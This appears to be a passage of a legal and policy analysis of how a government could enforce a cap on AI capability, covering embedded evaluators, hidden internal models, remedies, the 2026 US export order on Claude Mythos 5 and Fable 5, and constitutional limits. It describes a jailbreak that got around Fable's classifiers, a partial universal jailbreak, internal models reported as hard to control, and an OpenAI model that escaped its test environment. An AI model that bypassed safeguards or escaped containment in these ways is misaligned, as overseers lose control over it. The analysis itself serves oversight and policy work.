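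Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, are already in place at Anthropic. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

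The first major report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings relied on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Under a capability cap, the obvious solution would be to give the full report to the regulator and the redacted one to the public.

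OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints before release since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In mid-November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

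In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic grants and can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the promise not to veto reports partly answers the criticism. The objection about authority still holds, because both arrangements are voluntary. A company may also be less willing to admit evaluators if their findings could send its executives to prison, so a cap would need to make access a legal duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and Barnett suggests a similar arrangement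 for AI.

Employees can report violations that evaluators may not see. The EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers. The draft treaty would go much further by canceling any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers or their families, and obliging member countries to offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country, but only somewhat useful within a government's own territory, where it can demand records and send police. They considered paying for tips, but worried that this would look like bribing people to betray their own governments.

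### Models that outsiders have never seen

A breach of a release cap is public almost by definition, because customers use the new model and testers can compare it with X. A model kept inside the company has no customers or public scores. Its training may look like ordinary work on a permitted model, and the people who know otherwise are mostly employees who own shares in the company.

The gap between public and internal models now seems large. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could release the strongest models safely. The report relies on insiders' accounts and includes no measurements a regulator could use. But if it is right,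 a regulator who watched only released models would underestimate how capable the most advanced models are, and a company could break a training cap for months without any outward sign.

Outsiders can examine such models if the companies agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal model, with its unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The exercise covered whole companies and did not wait for a product launch, which is the right design for a limit on internal use. Its weakness for enforcement is that the company chooses which model to present as its best. An inspector would have to check that choice against the cluster logs and ask what the company had produced with any large block of computing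 time not used for a declared model.

### Preventing a model or containing it

Barnett argues that governments should stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because containing it afterwards would be far harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model. Inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of large sites before training, but afterwards they would have to monitor every small cluster that could run a copy.

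Requiring a developer to destroy the model would not ensure that every copy was gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many machines and saves checkpoints. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the model could do AI research, someone with a surviving copy could use it to find cheaper ways of training a successor.

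This is persuasive for a model so dangerous that a single surviving copy matters, but much less so for a cap set at an ordinary reference model. Someone who kept a forbidden model slightly better than GPT-4 would gain little over what they could legally download today, so a court could reasonably accept sworn statements and spot checks. Prevention also burdens harmless work from the start, through measures such as a worldwide register of chips and limits on research. Barnett accepts that the measures are less useful to governments willing to tolerate much less certainty.

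### Choosing a remedy

An injunction, a court order to stop, is most useful during training. The most capable models take months to train, so a court would have time to act if the developer had to announce the run in advance. Belfield proposes that regulators halt any run that fails to meet such requirements. But a run the size of GPT-4's would take only two and a half days on a 100,000-chip cluster, so an order would probably come too late.

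Fines are easy to impose, but they have to be very large to deter a company. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from a forbidden model and puts the chance of detection at one in four. A fine deters it only if it exceeds $40 billion, about 30 times what TD Bank paid. Better detection would help more than a harsher law, because at a 90% chance of detection, a fine of just over $11 billion would be enough. If the company may keep the model after paying, it can treat the fine as part of the model's cost.

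Seizure or deletion takes away what the developer gained from the training run. A court could order the developer to deposit the weights with the Office, delete all other copies and withdraw any product built on the model. If the developer disputes that the model exceeds X, seizure is more useful than immediate deletion because the Office can then test it. Nobody can verify that every other copy is gone, so the order would need to be backed by years of monitoring and a severe penalty for using the model again. Seizure or deletion would achieve very little for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

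Belfield proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. A regulator could withdraw that access without first determining how capable a model was, and the developer would struggle to train a successor. Under the draft treaty, a country found in violation might have to give up AI hardware. But a company often uses the same chips to serve millions of lawful customers, so a regulator might hesitate to cut off a large company. The sanction would also do little to stop the forbidden model, which could run on the few chips the developer still had.

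Prison terms, such as the 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill, can deter executives who might disregard a fine because shareholders would bear it. A prosecutor would have to show what each defendant knew, which is difficult when a training run involves hundreds of people and the law depends on a disputed test score. The threat of prison could also silence the engineers who would make the best witnesses, since many of them would have worked on the forbidden run. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, so they often promise immunity to the first participant who confesses.

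## Blocking a release: the US order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic shut both off for everyone the same evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

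### Ways to limit a release

The bluntest method is to withdraw the model altogether. Anyone with an account can check that the model is gone, but customers with harmless uses also lose access.

A developer can instead sell only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them, and then to about 40 more software companies. Vetting gets harder as the list grows. The government approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications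 company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company still vets customers for the latest version.

Safeguards limit what any customer can do with a model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests to Fable that involve hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Under the illustrative clause, models are tested without their safeguards, so Mythos and Fable would count as one model and the clause would ban both or neither.

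A delay holds a model back until other people have prepared for it. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The action against Anthropic was also partly meant to delay a model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

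All of these methods work only while the developer controls the weights and can refuse new prompts. People who have downloaded a model can often train its safeguards away, and nobody can practically contain the copies, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). If Fable had been an open-weight model, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but those downloaded over three days would have stayed in use. Even with a closed model, customers keep the answers they have already received, including any code or material for distillation.

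### From launch to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on 9 June. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

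Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on a call with White House officials about another matter, and he spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down. The two sides disagree about how that day went. A source familiar with Anthropic said the warning came unexpectedly, and Herrera and Nolan report a 90-minute deadline. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

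Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had taken them offline for everybody.

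After almost daily talks, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 on 26 June for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

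On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models, according to the summary in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). He also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

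| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | General public, with an extra classifier |

The version without cyber safeguards became available again before the version with them. That sequence makes sense if officials had more trust in a list of named customers than in the classifiers.

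### Two accounts of the weakness

Anthropic maintained from the start that the problem was minor. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, arguing that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman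 levels since last year" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking ability, and that Amodei had refused to fix them or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. We Got This Covered, drawing on Politico, reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

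The agency's verification doesn't settle the dispute, because the findings could be genuine but minor. Anthropic's comparison is better evidence because it specifies the models and tasks. Since weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the report did not demonstrate any ability special to Mythos. The comparison doesn't settle whether a determined attacker could have pushed the technique further. Anthropic thinks not, and reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic's launch announcement disclosed that, in a brief initial test, the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

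On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this bypass, but officials had other reasons for concern. Herrera and Nolan report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's sources said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

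These concerns called for different remedies. A faulty classifier needs repair, a suspect customer needs to be removed from a list, and unprepared government networks need time. Anthropic could not tell from the first letter which concern had prompted it, or therefore what would end the restriction. It went on to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming work.

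### An export licence for one company

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally imposes a new control by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. It can act faster by confidentially sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement for a particular item immediately and without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

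The June letter relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows Commerce to send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will use or obtain an item.

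That second provision fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's requirement covered a Canadian in Toronto and a German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for such breadth, but accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the claimed risk a factual basis. Commerce could answer that the provision covers diversion as well as direct use, and that a company unable to tell a Canadian customer from a Chinese officer cannot rule out diversion. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide control on almost any online service that spies might find useful.

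According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter covered four kinds of transfer: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France, unless the colleague is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

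To get a licence, Anthropic would have had to apply through a government website and wait. If it ignored the letter, it risked "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company therefore had little reason to leave the models on to test the order's legal theory.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The theory needed testing because most of Fable's users never received the model. They typed questions and got answers, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues is not an export.

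The argument starts from the text of the regulations, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable customer sees no weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on since and which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

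Congress seems to have shared this understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to American technology. Legislators would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power. This is only supporting evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about whether an agency has a power.

The essay also compares model access with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing a model's answer a release. The comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object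 code abroad can still be an export. For a customer in Canada, the better argument is that the model never left Anthropic's servers.

Commerce had a stronger legal case with foreign employees who handled the weights themselves, because giving a foreign colleague access to them is probably a release. But Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

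The government could reply that the models might be distilled, meaning that someone could copy their abilities by collecting their answers. Anthropic had itself complained of large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, so it could hardly call the danger theoretical. However, distillation takes an enormous number of prompts. The risk supports controls on customers who send that many, but it does little to justify cutting off those who send few, such as a lawyer in Montreal who wants a contract checked.

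Rozenshtein offers a better reply, based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which arguably include software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote instructions for such an attack, the instructions could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them to the customer.

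The Harvard essay responds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any outputs, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help develop. Commerce could fix both problems with a more specific letter. The essay also argues that answers Fable has not yet written are at most potential access, and this objection is harder to meet. Rozenshtein himself thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the same disputed facts as the political one.

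Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for ordinary customers, given BIS's earlier opinions, but Rozenshtein's seems more accurate for the weights and perhaps for particular outputs.

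### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statutes, and also invoked legal protections for the free flow of information.

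Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled. Judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, though Legion could reply that Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic, which had far more money at stake, had complied and negotiated. It therefore remains undecided whether access to a model can be an export.

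### What Congress asked

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the legal authority and the technical evidence behind the order. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide.

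The fifth question matters most for a capability cap. The members asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or also present in other public models, including open-weight ones. They also asked, "Has the Department evaluated all models against the same standard?" and requested the results if it had. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to make this comparison and be able to defend it in court.

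The members requested a response by 26 June, but Commerce does not appear to have published one. The closest thing to a response was testimony in July by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler denied that a phone call had led to the order and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI, not BIS, does the technical assessments, and that the government makes its own judgements about frontier models. In the reported testimony, he did not say whether anyone had run the same tests on rival models.

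The four members' second question was whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that § 4817 sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler instead said that "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to export licences. His answer did not address public notice.

### How the order differed from a cap

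Lutnick's letter named two models and set no capability limit. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and another developer could not have told from the letter whether its next model would be lawful. A general capability cap could hardly have blocked Fable 5 while allowing GPT-5.5 Pro, since Fable 5 scored only one point higher on Epoch AI's index.

The order did not forbid training either. Anthropic could keep the weights, study them and build a successor. Losing its foreign employees' help would have slowed that work if the restriction had lasted, but American staff could still use the models internally.

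The order differed from a cap even more clearly in how it ended. Fable returned on 1 July with an extra classifier and the same underlying model. Under a cap, better safeguards would not have brought it back. Officials also seem to have been reacting partly to Anthropic's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one official said the company's handling of the problem had destroyed trust, and the withdrawal letter relied heavily on promises of cooperation.

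Still, the government had shown that it could take a model off the world market in an evening if the developer ran the model on servers it controlled and chose to obey. The voluntary scheme for early government access is less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler said in July that if other companies did not follow it, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

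Some legislators wanted a power designed for the purpose. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, one of the four who had questioned Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran in July, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

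Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the existing export rules by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a control on them under 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Every developer would then know which thresholds matter. If one of those thresholds were the capability of a named model, the control would be close to a release cap. It would legally restrict only foreign access, but until companies can verify their customers' nationality, Americans would lose access too.

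## The legal powers a government would need, and their limits

Export law could at most support a cap on the capability of models released to foreigners. A government would need another legal basis to limit training or the models Americans may use. No US statute now in force appears to provide one for a general capability cap.

### Existing federal powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and demand information. President Biden used the power to demand information to impose the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110. A bold government lawyer might argue that the President could also use the allocation power to keep chips from any developer planning a forbidden training run.

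That would stretch a law Congress passed to get things made. An allocation order determines who may use scarce goods, but it doesn't make a finished model illegal. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, and a cap on AI capability is surely one. The Act could support reporting duties and perhaps a short diversion of computing power in an emergency, but probably not a cap.

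Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary scheme for early government access, contains the nearest thing to a capability threshold in federal policy. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they may help the government choose the trusted partners who get early access to it. Under section 3(c), the scheme authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

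Deleting section 3(c) would not let a president turn the threshold into a ban. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A cap by executive order would meet the same objection. But section 3(c) restrains only the voluntary scheme, and Commerce used a different law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that voluntary frameworks tend to harden when much of an industry joins them.

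### A new act of Congress

Congress could pass a cap under its power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power reached even cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing affects the national market. The link to interstate commerce is clearer for an unreleased model that a company uses to develop products for sale in every state. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it unlawful to build or own a nuclear reactor without a licence, is a precedent for banning possession.

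The other main safety bills before Congress would do much less than the Sanders–Casar bill. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). It would add a "shutdown-capability standard" to homeland security law (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Neither bill sets a maximum capability.

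House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a Senate bill as the most likely route to action that year, but reported that senators disagreed over how far it should go.

### State law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all impose duties on developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest by requiring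 annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer that does all this may build a model of any capability. New York came closer to a ban in an earlier version of its bill, which would have forbidden companies to release models that "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Even that ban depended on a model's risk of harm rather than its capability, and legislators removed it from the final law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that, across the country, the strictest state proposals failed and more moderate ones passed.

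A state could still try to limit these models under its general power to protect public safety. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. That decision would help a state defend a release cap covering sales to its own residents, but it would be less help in defending a ban on training in another state's data centres.

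Congress could also override state law. The draft Great American AI Act could displace all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the bill the best federal framework proposed up to that point, but thinks it preempts state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A state capability cap is none of these, so it might survive. A developer would argue that Congress, having given Commerce a carefully limited power to suspend models, left states no room to ban them outright.

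### The European Commission's recall power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest existing power of this kind. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

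The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers began. It does not appear to have recalled a model yet. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's power under Article 93 is a poor basis for a general cap, because the Commission has to justify each measure against a particular model. For example, it can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A rule removing every model more capable than GPT-5 from the market would apply without such an evaluation. Article 93 also covers only models on the EU market, so a company could train a forbidden model in California and keep it for its own research. A general cap would need new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states'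 governments.

### Free speech

In the United States, even a clearly worded act of Congress would face constitutional challenges, and developers would probably start with the First Amendment. A court would ask whether the cap restricts speech and, if so, whether it targets what the speech says. A law that does so must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most such laws fail. Other restrictions on speech face an easier test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. Under that test, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

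Developers would rely on two encryption cases. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. That ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but held that judges should also consider what the code can do.

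Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read source code, but nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn what their author thinks. Some researchers do study weights, but they are examining an object rather than reading a message. Training has an even weaker claim, since it consists of arithmetic on a company's own machines, with no audience.

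A developer's best argument in response is that a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by banning the tools of speech. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) it described the creation of information as speech. A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but courts have barely begun to consider whether they are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

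The government's best reply is that a cap bans any model that outscores X, whatever the model writes, so the easier test should apply. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed free speech was at stake, applied the easier test and unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The justices gave great weight to Congress's judgement about national security and did not require the least restrictive measure available.

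This reply works well for a training cap but is weaker for a ban on publishing open weights, because Bernstein also wanted to publish. If the Office's schedule of tests included one for how persuasive a model's political arguments are, developers could argue that the law punished speech for being convincing. They would also ask why the government had to ban harmless models above X, and the government would need evidence that case-by-case safety testing would not be enough.

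### Vagueness

Due process requires a criminal law to define what it forbids clearly enough that people can understand it and prosecutors can't invent the standard case by case. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The clause had left judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was.

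The Sanders–Casar ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence involves similar guesswork, which a scored comparison with a deposited model avoids. Courts also tolerate looser wording in business regulation, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means, as the Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). The illustrative clause gives companies such an answer, in a written finding, for a finished model but not for a planned training run, so the vagueness objection is stronger against a criminal cap on training.

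Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a government could hardly imprison someone for crossing a threshold it had refused to disclose. The Office could still keep its test questions secret, as professional licensing boards do, if it published the subjects and the pass mark.

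### Property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. When a rule merely reduces a property's value, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

A ban on future training takes little property from a developer under this test. The developer might have spent billions of dollars on chips, but it could use them for lawful work or sell them. It would have a much stronger claim to compensation if the law ordered it to delete a model that was legal when it was trained. In response, the government would cite *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), in which a brewer got no compensation after Kansas banned alcohol, although his brewery lost most of its value. Courts have been similarly unsympathetic to owners of other goods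 that legislators later decided were dangerous.

The law treats confiscation differently. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. The illustrative clause depends on a deposit of X's weights, so X's developer might claim payment too. It would keep its own copy, but the government would hold its trade secrets, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that trade secrets can be property. Congress could avoid most of the risk by paying for the deposit and forbidding the Office to disclose it. A developer that wins such a claim generally gets money, so the cap would stay in force.

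### Equal treatment

A cap would let one company keep selling the reference model while forbidding a rival to sell a slightly better one. The rival could claim that this denies it equal treatment. But for ordinary economic rules, courts ask only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for the distinction, and often supply a reason themselves.

*New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) resembles the rival's case. The city banned pushcart food sellers from its historic French Quarter but exempted those who had worked there for at least eight years, which left two companies in business. The Supreme Court upheld the exemption. Congress could just as rationally say that people have already lived with X and know its risks.

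The objection becomes more serious if officials apply the same cap differently to equally capable models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that a regulator hold equally capable models to the same standards and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. That safeguard was missing in June, when nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had tested rival models.

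### Laws that name a company

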